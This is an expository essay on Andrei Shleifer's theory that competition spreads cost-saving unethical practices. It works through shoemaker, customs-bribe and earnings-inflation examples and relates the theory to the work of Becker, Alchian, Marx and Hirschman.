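# The Theory That Competition Spreads Cost-Saving Unethical Practices

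## The claim and the economics it rests on

The theory that competition spreads cost-saving unethical practices is an economic explanation of how conduct that most people condemn can become normal in an industry. Such practices, which include hiring children and bribing a customs officer to overlook a tariff, are widely regarded as wrong and lower the costs of the firms that use them. In *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (2004), the Harvard economist Andrei Shleifer argued that competition is often at least as important a cause of such conduct as greed, the familiar explanation. If one shoe manufacturer saves money by hiring children and cuts its prices, a manufacturer who refuses to do the same earns less and may eventually have to close. Both the manufacturer who refuses and most of those who give in can be decent people.

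If children work in every factory of a district, that doesn't prove every owner there is greedy, since a few owners who did not mind employing children, plus enough competition, could lead the rest to do the same. The cause also affects what a reformer should try. Better owners would solve the problem if greed caused it, but if competition did, a better owner would face the same prices and rivals as the old one and would probably end up employing children too.

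People in such industries often defend themselves with the replacement argument, that refusing is pointless because someone else will do it. *The Morality of Markets* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 2023) collects examples from arms sellers, banks, doctors who overprescribe opioids, and farmers who warn that without cages the country would import cheaper and less humane meat. Shleifer's claim resembles this excuse but does not depend on it, because an owner in his account may know that refusing would spare some children and still be unable to afford to refuse. *The Morality of Markets* also contains the main theoretical reply to this line of thought, the "irrelevance result", a theorem that under certain conditions the intensity of competition makes no difference to firms' ethical choices.

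### What Shleifer does not claim

Shleifer discussed child labor, corruption, high executive pay, the manipulation of reported earnings and the commercial ventures of universities, and wrote that his point was "not to excuse or condemn" these practices. He granted that there was "undoubtedly some truth" in blaming high executive pay on greedy chief executives and weak boards, and added that competition for executives had also played a part.

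The claim is also narrower than the title of his paper might suggest. It covers misconduct that gives a firm an advantage over its rivals, usually by cutting costs. An owner who bullies the staff for amusement gains no such advantage, so competition gives other owners no reason to do the same. Where misconduct costs money, competition should discourage it. Shleifer described his analysis as closely related to a famous study of such a case, the economist Gary Becker's 1957 work on racial discrimination. As Kevin Murphy explains in Chicago Booth Review's *How Gary Becker Saw the Scourge of Discrimination* (2015), discrimination pushes down black workers' wages, so an employer who refuses to hire them must pay more for white workers of the same ability. Unprejudiced employers therefore have lower costs. According to an Open University course text, unprejudiced firms then enter the market, prices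 fall, and the discriminating firms eventually go out of business, unless something keeps new firms from entering.

Becker's employer gives up money to act on a prejudice, much as Shleifer's does to act on a scruple, and competition makes both expensive to keep. Becker did not expect competition to eliminate discrimination, partly because some customers share the prejudice and will pay extra to indulge it. Customers who will pay extra for ethical production could protect a scrupulous firm in the same way.

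Shleifer allowed that some practices people condemn as unethical may be efficient, in the economist's sense that no change could make somebody better off without making somebody else worse off. He thought ethics and efficiency often agree. The norm against corruption helps a government work fairly, and the norm against employing children comes partly from a wider concern about the strong abusing the weak. But norms can outlive their usefulness, as the old prohibition on charging interest did, and a norm that suits a rich country can do damage in a poor one. For many families in developing countries, he wrote, the alternative to a child's wage is malnutrition. He also thought that some supposedly ethical demands served narrow interests, including union campaigns to "Buy American" and for a living wage. Many readers will reject that last judgment, and he offers little argument for it beyond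 the unions' own stake in the matter. The claim about competition doesn't depend on it, because the claim requires only that a practice be both condemned and profitable.

Even conclusive proof that competition spreads a practice would not settle whether a government should stop it.

### Five economic terms

Price competition is rivalry in which sellers win customers by charging less. Suppose a bakery sells its standard loaf for $4, and a second bakery opens across the street selling much the same loaf for $3.90. The first baker has to match that price or lose customers. The more alike the loaves are, the harder it is to keep a higher price. At the extreme, buyers and sellers are what CORE Econ's *Glossary* calls price-takers, meaning that nobody can gain by trying to trade at any price other than the going one. A baker whose sourdough nobody else can match has more freedom to set its price.

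The markup is the gap between a product's price and the cost of making one more unit. If the flour, electricity and labor for one more loaf cost $3, a $4 loaf has a markup of $1.

Rent here means profit above what a firm needs to stay in business, not a payment on a lease. CORE Econ defines it more generally as the difference between what someone gets from a choice and what they would get from the next best alternative. Suppose the baker sells 60,000 loaves a year at that $1 markup and pays $20,000 for the premises and the oven, leaving her $40,000. If she could earn $35,000 working in a supermarket, her rent is $5,000. If the price then falls to $3.90 and she keeps every customer by matching it, her income drops to $34,000. She still makes a markup of 90 cents a loaf, but she earns no rent because the supermarket would pay her more. An owner can spend rent on ethical conduct without having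 a reason to close.

A normal good is something people buy more of when their income rises and less of when it falls. OpenStax's *How Changes in Income and Prices Affect Consumption Choices* gives the example of Kimberly, who has $1,000 a year to spend on concerts at $50 each and overnight trips at $200 each. She chooses eight concerts and three trips. With $2,000, she might choose twenty concerts and five trips, which would make both normal goods for her. An inferior good is something people buy less of when their income rises and more of when it falls. For example, a household that can afford steak may eat fewer hamburgers.

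Willingness to pay for ethics is the most money an owner or a customer will give up to avoid an unethical practice. A shopper who would pay up to a dollar more for a dozen eggs from uncaged hens will buy them if they cost 80 cents more, but not if they cost $1.20 more. A bakery owner who would give up as much as $3,000 a year to keep eggs from caged hens out of her cakes will do so if it costs her an extra $2,500 a year, but not if it costs $3,500.

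Shleifer's central assumption is that business owners value ethical conduct and that it is a normal good for them, so an owner whose income falls will give up less money for it. Competition can therefore change behavior well before anyone faces bankruptcy, because lower prices reduce owners' incomes, which in turn reduces their demand for ethical conduct.

The assumption is plausible but may not hold for every owner. Some may refuse to hire children as a fixed rule, in good years and bad, for as long as the business lasts. Competition can end their refusal only by driving them out of business. How far the theory applies therefore depends partly on how many owners would abandon their scruples if keeping them became too expensive, and partly on how close competition brings the others to closure.

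### Gentle commerce and coercive competition

People were arguing about whether markets improve or damage morals long before Shleifer's paper. In *Rival Interpretations of Market Society*, the economist Albert Hirschman (1982) traced the main positions and found that the camps had developed their views at great length while almost entirely ignoring each other.

The optimists dominated in the eighteenth century. Their position is known as *doux commerce*, or gentle commerce, and its best-known statement is in Montesquieu's *The Spirit of Laws* (1748), where he wrote that gentle manners and commerce are almost always found together. His word for manners, *moeurs*, covers more than politeness, and the Cambridge translation of the chapter, *About The Laws in The Relation that they have with Commerce* (2024), uses "gentle morals" instead. Montesquieu argued that trade lets nations learn about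 one another's ways and compare them. Condorcet and Thomas Paine later expressed similar views, and David Hume and Adam Smith credited commerce with encouraging industriousness, punctuality and honesty.

Montesquieu's view of commerce was less one-sided than his reputation suggests. In the passage that Liberty Fund reprints as *Montesquieu thought that commerce improves manners*, he adds that commercial laws "corrupt the purest morals" while refining barbarous ones.

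The eighteenth-century writers seldom explained how any of this worked. The most detailed account Hirschman could find was in a commercial handbook by Samuel Ricard, first published in 1704. Ricard thought a merchant learns to be honest because he needs honesty to succeed, and avoids scandal "for fear of damaging his credit standing." Even if he does not avoid vice, he at least looks respectable. The weakness of this theory is that it relies on reputation, and a merchant has much less to fear when he can cut costs where no customer or lender will see it.

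In *Capital Volume One* (1867), Karl Marx wrote about employers who worked people, including children, to exhaustion. He denied that this outcome depended "on the good or ill will of the individual capitalist." Competition confronted each capitalist with "external coercive laws." As an example, he cited a petition from early 1863 in which 26 Staffordshire pottery firms, including Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, asked for legislation. The firms wrote that they deplored the evils in their trade but that no agreement among the manufacturers could prevent them. In his preface, Marx applied the same idea to his method. He would treat capitalists and landlords as "personifications of economic categories," and his standpoint could "less than any other" hold the individual responsible for social relations that had formed him.

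Shleifer's account of how competition compels owners to act is close to Marx's. But the owner's conscience hardly matters to Marx's argument, while in Shleifer's it matters a good deal as long as the owner has rent to spend on it. Unlike Marx, Shleifer also expects competition to improve conduct in the long run.

Neither of them relies here on the complaint that markets make people worse by changing what they value. In Shleifer's mechanism, markets change what people do, given the values they already have. His owner can end up hiring children while thinking as badly of child labor as before. The complaint about values also has a long history. Hirschman found conservative critics in England making it in the 1730s, and Marx and Engels wrote in the *Communist Manifesto* that capitalism was corroding love, family and patriotism.

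Hirschman also noticed that economists who favored markets could not easily use the *doux-commerce* argument, because their case for efficiency rested on perfect competition, in which buyers and sellers are anonymous and have no lasting dealings. Ricard's merchant behaves well because he will meet the same people again. A seller in a perfectly competitive market has no such acquaintances and earns no rent. This helps to reconcile the two traditions, since commerce may well civilize where traders know one another and earn comfortable profits, but do much less good where they are interchangeable and barely cover their costs.

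### Three forces that might reverse the pressure

Rising incomes, customers who pay for ethical production, and law enforcement could, in principle, reverse the pressure. Shleifer put his hopes in rising incomes and doubted the other two, at least in the short run.

Shleifer doubted that customers would eventually solve the problem, as some economists expect. Their reasoning is that if public opinion turns against child labor, firms that employ only adults should be able to charge more. In the short run, Shleifer wrote, "people want cheaper shoes, and most do not care who makes them," and a subcontractor who refuses to hire children will not survive until tastes change. Even in the long run, he added, competition need not promote ethical values. He accepted that protests and boycotts could move a company like Nike, which earns rents from its name, but thought they would rarely work on firms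 without such rents.

He was only slightly more hopeful about regulation. Governments ban child labor and many kinds of bribery, but not every government means well, and many have little power to enforce their laws. He thought that a government that fights cost-cutting competition will probably lose.

He nevertheless rejected the conclusion that stronger competition around the world must be making conduct worse. Competition also drives innovation and growth, and people in richer societies are willing to pay more for ethical behavior, "through both government enforcement and private choice." He also cited the economist Benjamin Friedman, who argued that growth changes moral beliefs themselves, replacing tribal loyalties with more inclusive ones.

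The three forces are therefore not independent. Higher incomes act largely through customers and laws, which Shleifer thought too weak to rely on in the short run. The optimistic argument also concerns the income of people other than the baker. When the second bakery opens, the first baker becomes poorer, while the rest of the town becomes slightly richer because bread is cheaper. Shleifer treats ethics as a normal good in both halves of his argument, so the baker will now pay less for it and her neighbors will pay more. She will keep caged-hen eggs out of her cakes only if some of her neighbors' willingness to pay reaches her, through the price of her cakes or a law that also binds the bakery across the street.

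## How a cost-saving practice spreads from one firm to its rivals

In Shleifer's account, one firm adopts a practice that lowers its costs, the market price falls, rivals' incomes fall, and the rivals either adopt the practice or close. The step most open to doubt is that one firm's lower costs would reduce the market price. A shoemaker who saves a dollar a pair by hiring children may earn more by charging the old price than by cutting it.

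*Pass-Through of Own and Rival Cost Shocks* (Muehlegger and Sweeney, 2017) measured how American oil refiners' prices respond to changes in their own and their rivals' costs. Between 2008 and 2015, the fracking boom nearly doubled the country's crude oil production. Refiners near the new wells, with equipment suited to light oil, could buy crude much more cheaply, while the costs of other refiners making identical products hardly changed. A refiner's price moved by only five to seven cents when only its own costs changed by a dollar, but by about a dollar when costs changed by that much across the whole industry.

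If shoemaking works like refining, the first shoemaker to hire children keeps nearly all of the saving, and rivals feel little pressure until the practice has spread. Refining may be a special case, since nobody had built a new American refinery since the early 1980s, whereas a shoemaker can rent another room and hire more children. A firm that can grow quickly will push the price down sooner. Even so, the first firms to adopt the practice probably do so because the saving tempts them, and the pressure on others comes later.

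### The shoemakers

Suppose each shoemaker in a district sells 1,000 pairs a month at the going price. A pair costs $9 to make with adult labor and $8 with child labor, so refusing to hire children costs an owner $1,000 a month. Suppose also that a typical owner will give up at most half of the income that child labor would bring.

| Price of a pair | Monthly income with adult labor | Monthly income with child labor | Share given up by refusing | What the typical owner does |
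|---|---|---|---|---|
| $11.00 | $2,000 | $3,000 | One third | Refuses |
| $10.00 | $1,000 | $2,000 | Half | Refuses |
| $9.50 | $500 | $1,500 | Two thirds | Hires children |
| $9.00 | $0 | $1,000 | All of it | Hires children |
| $8.75 | A loss of $250 | $750 | More than all of it | Hires children or closes |

Refusing to hire children costs the shop the same amount in every row, but the income it could earn by hiring them shrinks. At $9.50, the shop would still make $500 a month with adult workers, so it is in no danger of closing. The owner hires children anyway, because refusing would now mean giving up two thirds of what the shop could earn.

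Below $9, however, an owner who refuses to hire children loses money every month. Shleifer writes that competitors must hire children too "or be driven out of business," and adds in parentheses that in "a less extreme world" their willingness to pay for refusing declines with their profits. The first effect can be called the survival channel, which applies to owners who cannot cover their costs if they refuse. The second can be called the income channel, which applies to owners who can still afford to refuse but are now less willing to.

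The income channel depends on owners' preferences. It has no effect on an owner who would give up everything rather than hire a child, or on one who gives harm a fixed weight relative to profit, as Dewatripont and Tirole assume. An owner of either kind who refused at $10 would still refuse at $9.01. The survival channel doesn't depend on preferences, because at $8.75 every owner who refuses loses $250 a month. This channel also appears in Dewatripont and Tirole's model, where intense competition can put the most scrupulous firms "in the red" unless investors with strong principles are willing to cover the losses.

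Some owners may close before the price reaches $9. An owner who could earn $300 a month in another trade has a reason to leave once the price drops below $9.30.

The two channels also call for different remedies. Moral persuasion can work against the income channel. An owner persuaded to give up as much as three quarters of the possible income, instead of half, will refuse the practice until the price falls below about $9.33. At $8.75, persuasion can only cause more firms to close.

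### How a few owners can change a whole district

Suppose the district has a hundred shoemakers, ninety who are typical and ten who don't mind employing children. The price starts at $10.05 and falls by one cent for each shop that switches to child labor, so customers receive the whole saving once every shop has switched, much as they did in oil refining.

At a price of $10.05, the ninety refuse, because the $1,000 they give up is slightly less than half of the $2,050 they could earn. The ten switch, and the price falls to $9.95. The ninety would now give up $1,000 of a possible $1,950, which is more than half, so they switch too and the price falls to $9.05.

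No shop has closed. Each owner now earns $1,050 a month, the same as the ninety earned before anyone hired a child, and shoe buyers have received the entire saving. Yet an owner who went back to hiring only adults would earn only about $50 a month. A ban on child labor that applied to all hundred owners would cost the ninety nothing if people still bought as many shoes at the old price. The Staffordshire potters who asked Parliament for legislation in 1863 may have been in a similar position.

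A slightly higher starting price would have stopped the practice from spreading. If shoes had sold for $10.30, the same ten owners would have brought the price down only to $10.20, and the other ninety would have kept refusing. More than thirty owners would have had to switch before the rest gave in. Two districts with identical owners can therefore end up with very different conduct because of a 25-cent difference in the starting price of shoes.

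### The pressure on families

Shleifer also argued that parents who send their children to work gain an advantage over other families in competing "for food or for status," which pushes the other families to do the same. He thought that competition among either employers or families would be enough to bring children into the labor force.

He did not spell out the mechanism, but one possibility is competition for housing. Suppose twenty families want the ten decent houses near the workshops. A family with a child's wage can offer more rent, so families whose children are in school must find the extra money or move somewhere worse. If all twenty send their children to work, rents rise and there are still only ten decent houses. Competition for status is similar, because one family can rise only if another falls. But where farmers can grow more food, the extra wages may leave every family better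 fed.

Both channels have a counterpart among parents. Some could still manage without a child's wage but find that school now means giving up too much that the family could otherwise have. Others can't feed the household without that wage. The two sides of the market can also reinforce each other, because when more families send children to look for work, children's wages are likely to fall and employers save more by hiring them.

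### Becker's theory of discrimination

Shleifer modeled his argument on Becker's *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957), in which some employers have a "taste for discrimination." Black (1999) explains in *Investigating the link between competition and discrimination* that an employer with such a taste against women hires fewer women than would maximize profits. Becker measured the strength of a prejudice by how much a person will give up to indulge it. He defended this measure in his encyclopedia article *Discrimination, Economic*, arguing that a hatred cannot be very strong if the person who feels it is reluctant to pay for it.

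Charles and Guryan (2007), in *Prejudice and The Economics of Discrimination*, set out the model in a simple form. An employer's satisfaction is

V = π − dL

where π is profit, L is the number of black workers the firm employs, and d is the employer's prejudice, expressed as a sum of money for each of them. The employer therefore acts as if a black worker cost the wage plus d.

Suppose black and white workers are equally productive, but white workers earn $20 an hour and black workers earn $17. An employer whose prejudice adds $2 an hour to the perceived cost of a black worker sees that cost as $19 and hires only black workers. An employer whose prejudice adds $5 sees the cost as $22, hires only white workers, and pays $3 an hour more than necessary. The $3 wage gap equals the amount that prejudice adds for an employer who is indifferent between the two groups. The most prejudiced employers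 have no effect on the gap, because black workers find jobs with less prejudiced ones.

The economist Kenneth Arrow objected that the prejudice-based theory of employer discrimination "predicts the absence of the phenomenon it was designed to explain," because competition should eventually drive prejudiced employers out of business. Shleifer's argument relies on a parallel prediction that competition should eventually drive out employers with scruples.

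Charles and Guryan found some evidence for Becker's theory when they compared white Americans' answers to survey questions about race, collected between 1972 and 2004, with the wages of black and white men in each state. The wage gap was closely related to their estimate of the indifferent employer's prejudice and unrelated to that of the most prejudiced whites. Both results held after they allowed for differences in skill. The findings support Becker's account of who hires whom, but they don't show that competition eventually removes prejudiced employers.

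According to the magazine Reason, a study by Sandra Black and Elizabeth Brainerd found that the gap between men's and women's pay narrowed in manufacturing industries dominated by a few large firms as international trade exposed those industries to competition. This is what one would expect if employers could no longer afford to discriminate, though pay gaps can narrow for other reasons.

Becker wrote that discrimination nevertheless "at times even flourishes" in competitive economies, and Charles and Guryan review several explanations. A talented owner may earn enough extra profit from that talent to pay for a prejudice, the costs of expanding may hold back less prejudiced rivals, and some owners may accept a lower return on their money. Any of these conditions would also help a scrupulous shoemaker stay in business.

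Charles and Guryan's own explanation is that a prejudiced employer who closes has to find a job, perhaps alongside the people he wanted to avoid, so he may prefer to stay in business on a lower income. A shoemaker who closes rather than hire children could face a similar problem if the only jobs left are in workshops that employ them.

Becker's theory, at least as Charles and Guryan present it, supports only one of Shleifer's two channels, the survival channel. The sum d does not depend on the employer's wealth, so falling profits may shrink a prejudiced employer's business but will not reduce his prejudice. The income channel comes from Shleifer's further assumption that ethical conduct is a normal good, and evidence about discrimination gives it little support.

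People whose preferences cost them money also tend to ask the government for help. Becker noted that market participants in the United States, South Africa and elsewhere had persuaded their governments to protect them from the "unfair" competition of minorities. The Staffordshire potters had a far better cause, but they too were asking the state to help them afford to act on their preference.

### Selection without intention

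Markets can also change the conduct of an industry even if no owner notices the pressure or responds to it, as the economist Armen Alchian showed in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). Alchian, who was not writing about ethics, argued that economists could explain what firms do without assuming that owners know how to maximize profits, because firms that make profits survive and "those who suffer losses disappear," whatever the owners were thinking.

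In one of his examples, thousands of travelers leave Chicago on roads they picked at random, and only one road has gasoline stations. Soon only the travelers on that road are still moving. An observer might credit them with foresight, although they were just lucky.

Child labor can therefore spread among the shoemakers even if no owner changes whom they hire. Suppose half of the shops have always hired children, the other half never will, and the price falls to $8.75. The shops that hire only adults run out of money and close, and the others take over their customers. Eventually, children make every pair of shoes in the district.

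Asking owners about their decisions may reveal little about the effects of competition. Alchian made the same point about wages. Suppose wages rise and every businessman surveyed says he has not adjusted his workforce. Firms that happen to use less labor will still have lower costs and a better chance of surviving, so the average firm will end up using less labor.

Alchian expected owners to copy whatever successful firms seemed to have in common rather than act at random, often without knowing which practices had produced the success. A shoemaker might hire the same cheap subcontractor as a thriving rival and never ask why the subcontractor is cheap. Misconduct could spread this way among people who would have refused to take part if asked directly.

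Alchian stressed, however, that a firm needs only positive profits to survive selection, not the highest possible profits. At $9.05 a shop with adult workers makes only $50 a month, but it can stay open if the owner accepts that. Its rivals make $1,050 and have more money to expand, so the shop's share of the industry may shrink even if it never closes.

Luck can also help a firm survive. Alchian illustrated this with an example from the mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the player who won the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. Similarly, a firm that has refused to hire children for a century may have been lucky, so its age alone doesn't prove that refusing is good for business.

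### What the argument assumes

The argument needs five conditions, and the shoemakers help to show what happens when each one fails.

- The practice must lower the firm's own costs. A child who earns a third less than an adult but makes half as many shoes costs more per pair, so even an owner with no scruples would prefer the adult. Becker observed that where equal-pay laws keep the wages of minorities from falling, discriminating costs employers nothing and they do more of it. By the same reasoning, if child labor saved nothing, refusing it would be free, and owners who disliked it even slightly would refuse.

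- Customers must not penalize the practice too heavily. If shoes made by children sold for a dollar less, the whole advantage would disappear. A smaller penalty may be enough. Suppose shoes made by adults sell for $9.50 and shoes made by children for $8.90. A typical owner who refuses gives up $400 out of a possible $900, which is less than half, and so keeps refusing at a price that would otherwise have led to child labor. Customers can do this only if they know who made the shoes. If they gain from the misconduct themselves, the pressure on owners increases.

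- Rents must be thin. Maas, in *Fracking, Oil Prices, and the Pass-Through of Input Costs*, reports that refiners with a dominant share of their market cut prices less than others and earned higher profits, while in more competitive markets customers received most of the saving. A shoemaker with similar market power could afford to refuse, but one who didn't care about children could also employ them and keep the money. Where rents are large, conduct depends much more on who owns the firm.

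- Punishment must be unlikely or mild. Child labor saves each shop $12,000 a year. A $50,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of being caught each year costs an average of $5,000, which leaves most of the advantage in place. If the chance rises to three in ten, the average cost is $15,000 and hiring children no longer pays. The law then helps scrupulous owners twice, by removing the temptation and by stopping their rivals from pushing down the price.

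- Some firm must be willing to go first. Alchian wrote that how common a kind of behavior becomes depends on its chance of being tried as well as its chance of surviving once somebody tries it. More rivals make a first attempt more likely. If each owner has a 5 percent chance of being someone who doesn't mind child labor, the chance of finding at least one such owner is about 40 percent among ten firms and more than 99 percent among a hundred. But one small shop among a hundred barely moves the price, so the practice will spread only if several owners adopt it or the first can grow quickly. If neither happens, the other owners can go on refusing, although a new competitor with cheaper shoes could still change that.

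## Bribery, inflated earnings and the theory's other examples

Of Shleifer's four other examples, bribery is the closest to child labor, but only some bribes lower a firm's costs. He relied on a distinction that he and the economist Robert Vishny had drawn a decade earlier. *Corruption* (1993) defined government corruption as officials selling government property for personal gain, and separated cases where the official also cheats the government of the money it is owed from cases where the government is paid.

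### Bribes that lower costs

In corruption with theft, an official takes a bribe and excuses the payer from a tax or tariff. Suppose an importer brings in 1,000 coats that cost $50 each, and the tariff is 20 percent, or $10,000. A customs officer offers to waive it for $2,000. The importer saves $8,000, the officer gains $2,000, and the treasury loses $10,000.

An honest importer's coats now cost $60 each, and a briber's cost $52. If enough importers pay bribes that the price falls to $55, honest importers lose $5 on every coat while bribers make $3. Shleifer and Vishny gave a similar example of trucks that cross a border after paying a small bribe, and concluded that importers who pay the duty "will not survive." Bribes that let firms avoid a regulation instead of a tax can have the same effect. In *When competition corrupts*, Basu, McGavock and Zhang model firms that can pay a bribe to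 avoid installing legally required environmental safeguards. In their model, honest firms leave once the market becomes competitive enough.

The importer and the customs officer both gain from corruption with theft, so neither has a reason to report it to the police. This makes it harder to detect than child labor, which neighbors and inspectors can see.

Sequeira and Djankov (2014), in *Corruption and firm behavior*, observed such deals. They recruited clearing agents, the brokers who take cargo through customs, to record the bribes on a random sample of 1,300 shipments through the ports of Maputo in Mozambique and Durban in South Africa. About 53 percent of the shipments through Maputo involved a bribe, most often to evade a tariff. Those bribes were typically only about 0.2 percent of the duty owed. At that rate, the bribe in the coat example would have been $20.

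Observers also shadowed the agents for part of the study. Agents reported about 15 percent fewer bribes when an observer was present, but the drop was smaller for bribes to evade tariffs. Sequeira and Djankov suggest that officials may have felt less ashamed of asking for a bribe when both sides stood to benefit.

So the assumption that the practice lowers costs is very well supported here. It is much less certain that the saving reaches customers and puts pressure on rivals, because the study measured bribes, not the prices importers charged. An importer who can still sell coats at $60 may keep the extra $8 a coat, in which case greed is enough to explain the bribe.

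Competition may still make the bribe more tempting. According to an argument in the Global Anticorruption Blog's *What Is the Effect of Market Competition on Corruption?*, a monopolist can recover much of a duty by raising prices, while an importer with many rivals can use a waived duty to undercut them and win customers. But firms also bribe officials to keep competitors out. According to an analysis in the online magazine ProMarket, an established firm's willingness to bribe depends on the profits it expects the bribe to protect. The firms paying these bribes have large rents to defend, unlike the firms in Shleifer's example, which earn hardly any.

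### Bribes that raise costs

In corruption without theft, the official gives the government the full fee and keeps an extra payment. Suppose an importer needs a permit that costs $100, and the official refuses to issue it without another $200. The permit then costs the importer $300. A rival who pays only $100 has an advantage, and the importer has good reason to complain.

Firms pay this kind of bribe because they can't operate without the permit, whatever their rivals do, so competition between firms doesn't spread it. Competition between officials can even eliminate it. If three offices issue the same permit, an importer asked for a $200 bribe at one can try the next, and Shleifer and Vishny argued that this would push the bribe toward zero.

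South African importers who used Maputo faced demands of this kind. They owed Mozambique no tariff on goods passing through, only a refundable deposit, but customs officers could threaten to increase the deposit. Firms whose goods fell into a high Mozambican tariff category were the most exposed. Sequeira and Djankov found that these firms were willing to haul their cargo an average of 319 kilometers farther to avoid the port. In the most extreme case, the detour could cost about three times as much as the bribe. Firms said they disliked not knowing how much an officer would demand. Firms that gain from a bribe would have no reason to make such a detour, so the two kinds of corruption do seem to affect businesses in opposite ways.

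Corruption without theft can also lower a firm's costs, though. Suppose a fruit importer pays a $200 bribe to move a container to the front of the queue, which saves $500 worth of fruit from rotting. The government still receives its full fee, but the importer's costs fall by $300. Sequeira and Djankov group such deals with tariff evasion because the payer and the official share a gain. Their grouping suits Shleifer's argument better than his own does, since a bribe affects rivals through the payer's costs, not through lost government revenue. If every fruit importer starts paying, the queue is as long as before and each importer is $200 poorer.

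### Buying a government post

If only corruption with theft helps firms compete, competition among firms doesn't explain why corruption without theft is so common. Shleifer attributes it to competition among officials. In some countries, senior officials auction the posts with the best opportunities for collecting bribes.

Suppose a customs post that pays $6,000 a year is auctioned to applicants who could earn $5,000 elsewhere. An honest applicant would pay at most $1,000 for a year in the post. An applicant who expects to collect $9,000 in bribes would pay up to $10,000, and will win the auction. Bribes are worth the same to this applicant whether they come from importers who are glad to avoid a tariff or from importers who resent paying extra for a permit, so the auction spreads both kinds of corruption. It also makes reform harder, because an official who has paid $8,000 for a post will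 lose money if the bribes stop.

Shleifer wrote that honest officials "simply cannot afford the appointments," but the evidence is less clear-cut. In *Jobs for Sale*, Weaver (2021) studied hiring in the health bureaucracy of a developing country, where successful applicants paid bribes averaging 17 months' salary. The Center for Global Development's summary compares the process to a sealed-bid auction won by the highest bidder. Yet the people who bought their jobs appeared to be about as good as those a merit-based process would have selected. Services were good when the wealthier applicants for a job also tended to be the better ones, and poor when they tended to be worse.

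Weaver's measure of quality does not cover honesty, so some of these recruits may have been both competent and corrupt. But the result shows that the ability to collect bribes is not the only thing that wins an auction. Someone with savings might pay 17 months' salary for a secure job and recover the money honestly over a long career. Shleifer's claim is more convincing for a customs post, where bribes can be many times the salary, than for a hospital job.

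### Inflated earnings

Shleifer observed that many companies made their profits look better during the technology boom that ended in 2000. They published figures that did not follow standard accounting rules, smoothed their growth from year to year, and changed their assumptions about pension funds. A company with a $1 billion pension fund could add $10 million to its reported profit by assuming that the fund would earn 9 percent a year instead of 8. Some companies went further and broke the law.

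Higher reported profits can raise a company's share price, which lowers its cost of capital (what it gives up to obtain money from investors). Suppose two companies are each truly worth $100 million, have 10 million shares, and need another $20 million. The honest company's shares trade at $10, so it sells 2 million new ones, and its original shareholders keep 83 percent of a company now worth $120 million. The other company exaggerates its profits until its shares trade at $20. It sells only 1 million new shares, and its original shareholders keep 91 percent. The exaggeration leaves them about $9 million better off, at the expense of the people who bought the new shares.

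The exaggerating company can also use its shares to buy the honest one. Suppose it offers 0.7 of its own shares for each of the honest company's before either company has raised money. At market prices, the offer is worth $14 for a $10 share, so the honest company's shareholders accept. The combined company is truly worth $200 million and has 17 million shares. Once investors learn the truth, each share is worth about $11.76, and shareholders who accepted the offer and kept their new shares have about $8.24 for each original $10 share.

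Some economists expected investors to eventually punish dishonest companies with a higher cost of capital. Shleifer replied that honest firms might not survive as independent companies "long enough for reality to intervene." Young companies that had to keep selling shares to pay their bills faced a more immediate danger, because they could run out of money.

Companies can face pressure to inflate their earnings even when investors aren't fooled, because they may have to exaggerate just to get credit for what they earned. Suppose investors assume that every company overstates its profits by 10 percent, and mark down every report accordingly. A company that earned $100 million and reports $110 million gets credit for the correct amount, while one that earned $100 million and reports it honestly gets credit for only about $91 million.

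Some direct evidence suggests that companies exaggerate for this reason. *Causes and Consequences of Earnings Manipulation* (Dechow, Sloan and Sweeney, 1996) examined companies that the US Securities and Exchange Commission had accused of breaking accounting rules. It found that a desire to raise outside money cheaply was an important motive, even after controlling for motives that arise from companies' contracts. But these companies were also more likely to have boards dominated by management, which supports the explanation that weak boards are to blame. Even a company with no rivals would want to raise money cheaply, so this motive does not depend on competition.

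Greed is a simpler explanation for inflated earnings. Melese, writing for the Library of Economics and Liberty, describes managers who overstate revenue to increase the value of their own stock options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. Shareholders are the victims in that account, whereas in Shleifer's, existing shareholders gain at the expense of new ones. Shleifer cited evidence that companies inflate their reported profits just before they make acquisitions and just before their executives exercise stock options. The evidence on acquisitions fits his explanation, but greed explains the evidence on stock options at least as well.

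Takeovers also make the two explanations hard to separate. A shareholder of the honest company who sells straight after the deal receives $14 for a $10 share, but the executives may lose their jobs. If they inflate profits to keep the company independent, competition has created the takeover threat, but they are protecting themselves more than the company's owners.

Shleifer does not address a bigger difficulty, which is that these accounting practices spread during a boom, when shareholders were becoming richer and, if ethical conduct is a normal good, should have been demanding more of it. The income channel therefore explains very little, and the argument has to rest on companies' need to survive. That may be enough to explain the conduct of a young company running out of cash, but it is a weak explanation for a large and profitable one.

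### Executive pay

Shleifer counts high executive pay as a cost-saving practice because the right executive can save a company more on capital than he or she costs in salary. Suppose a chief executive is persuasive enough to lift the share price from $10 to $20 before the company sells its new shares. As in the earlier example, this is worth about $9 million to the existing shareholders, even if the executive adds nothing to profits. If several companies want the same person, their bids could push the pay close to $9 million. A company that refuses to bid has to raise money at $10 a share while its rivals raise theirs at $20.

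High executive pay is usually blamed on greed and weak boards, but Shleifer thought it "equally plausible" that shareholders had been happy to pay for a rising share price. His main evidence is that pay soared during the boom, especially at companies with very high share prices, but both explanations predict that. An executive with a large package of stock options becomes rich whenever the share price rises, whether the board negotiated hard or did as it was told. A better test would be whether pay rose most at companies that were about to issue shares or buy other firms, as Shleifer's account implies, or at companies whose chief executives controlled their boards.

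Companies undoubtedly compete for executives, but the argument also assumes that a board can tell in advance who can raise a share price. This is its weakest assumption, because in a boom nearly every chief executive looks able to do so.

### Universities

Shleifer took his last example from Derek Bok, a former president of Harvard, who had complained in a 2003 book that universities were becoming too commercial. Bok worried that profitable sports teams were lowering admission standards, that commercial research was distorting scientists' priorities and encouraging secrecy, and that for-profit online courses were taking attention away from universities' own students.

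As Shleifer acknowledged, commercial activities raise a university's revenue rather than lower the cost of educating a student, so they put pressure on rivals in a different way. Suppose a university earns $1 million a year from online courses and uses it to offer 20 professors at a neighboring university an extra $50,000 each. The neighbor needs $1 million a year to keep them, so it starts selling online courses too. If it then matches the offers, the professors stay with higher salaries, and both universities depend on a business that neither may have wanted. The professors receive the gain, much as the shoe buyers did when every workshop hired children.

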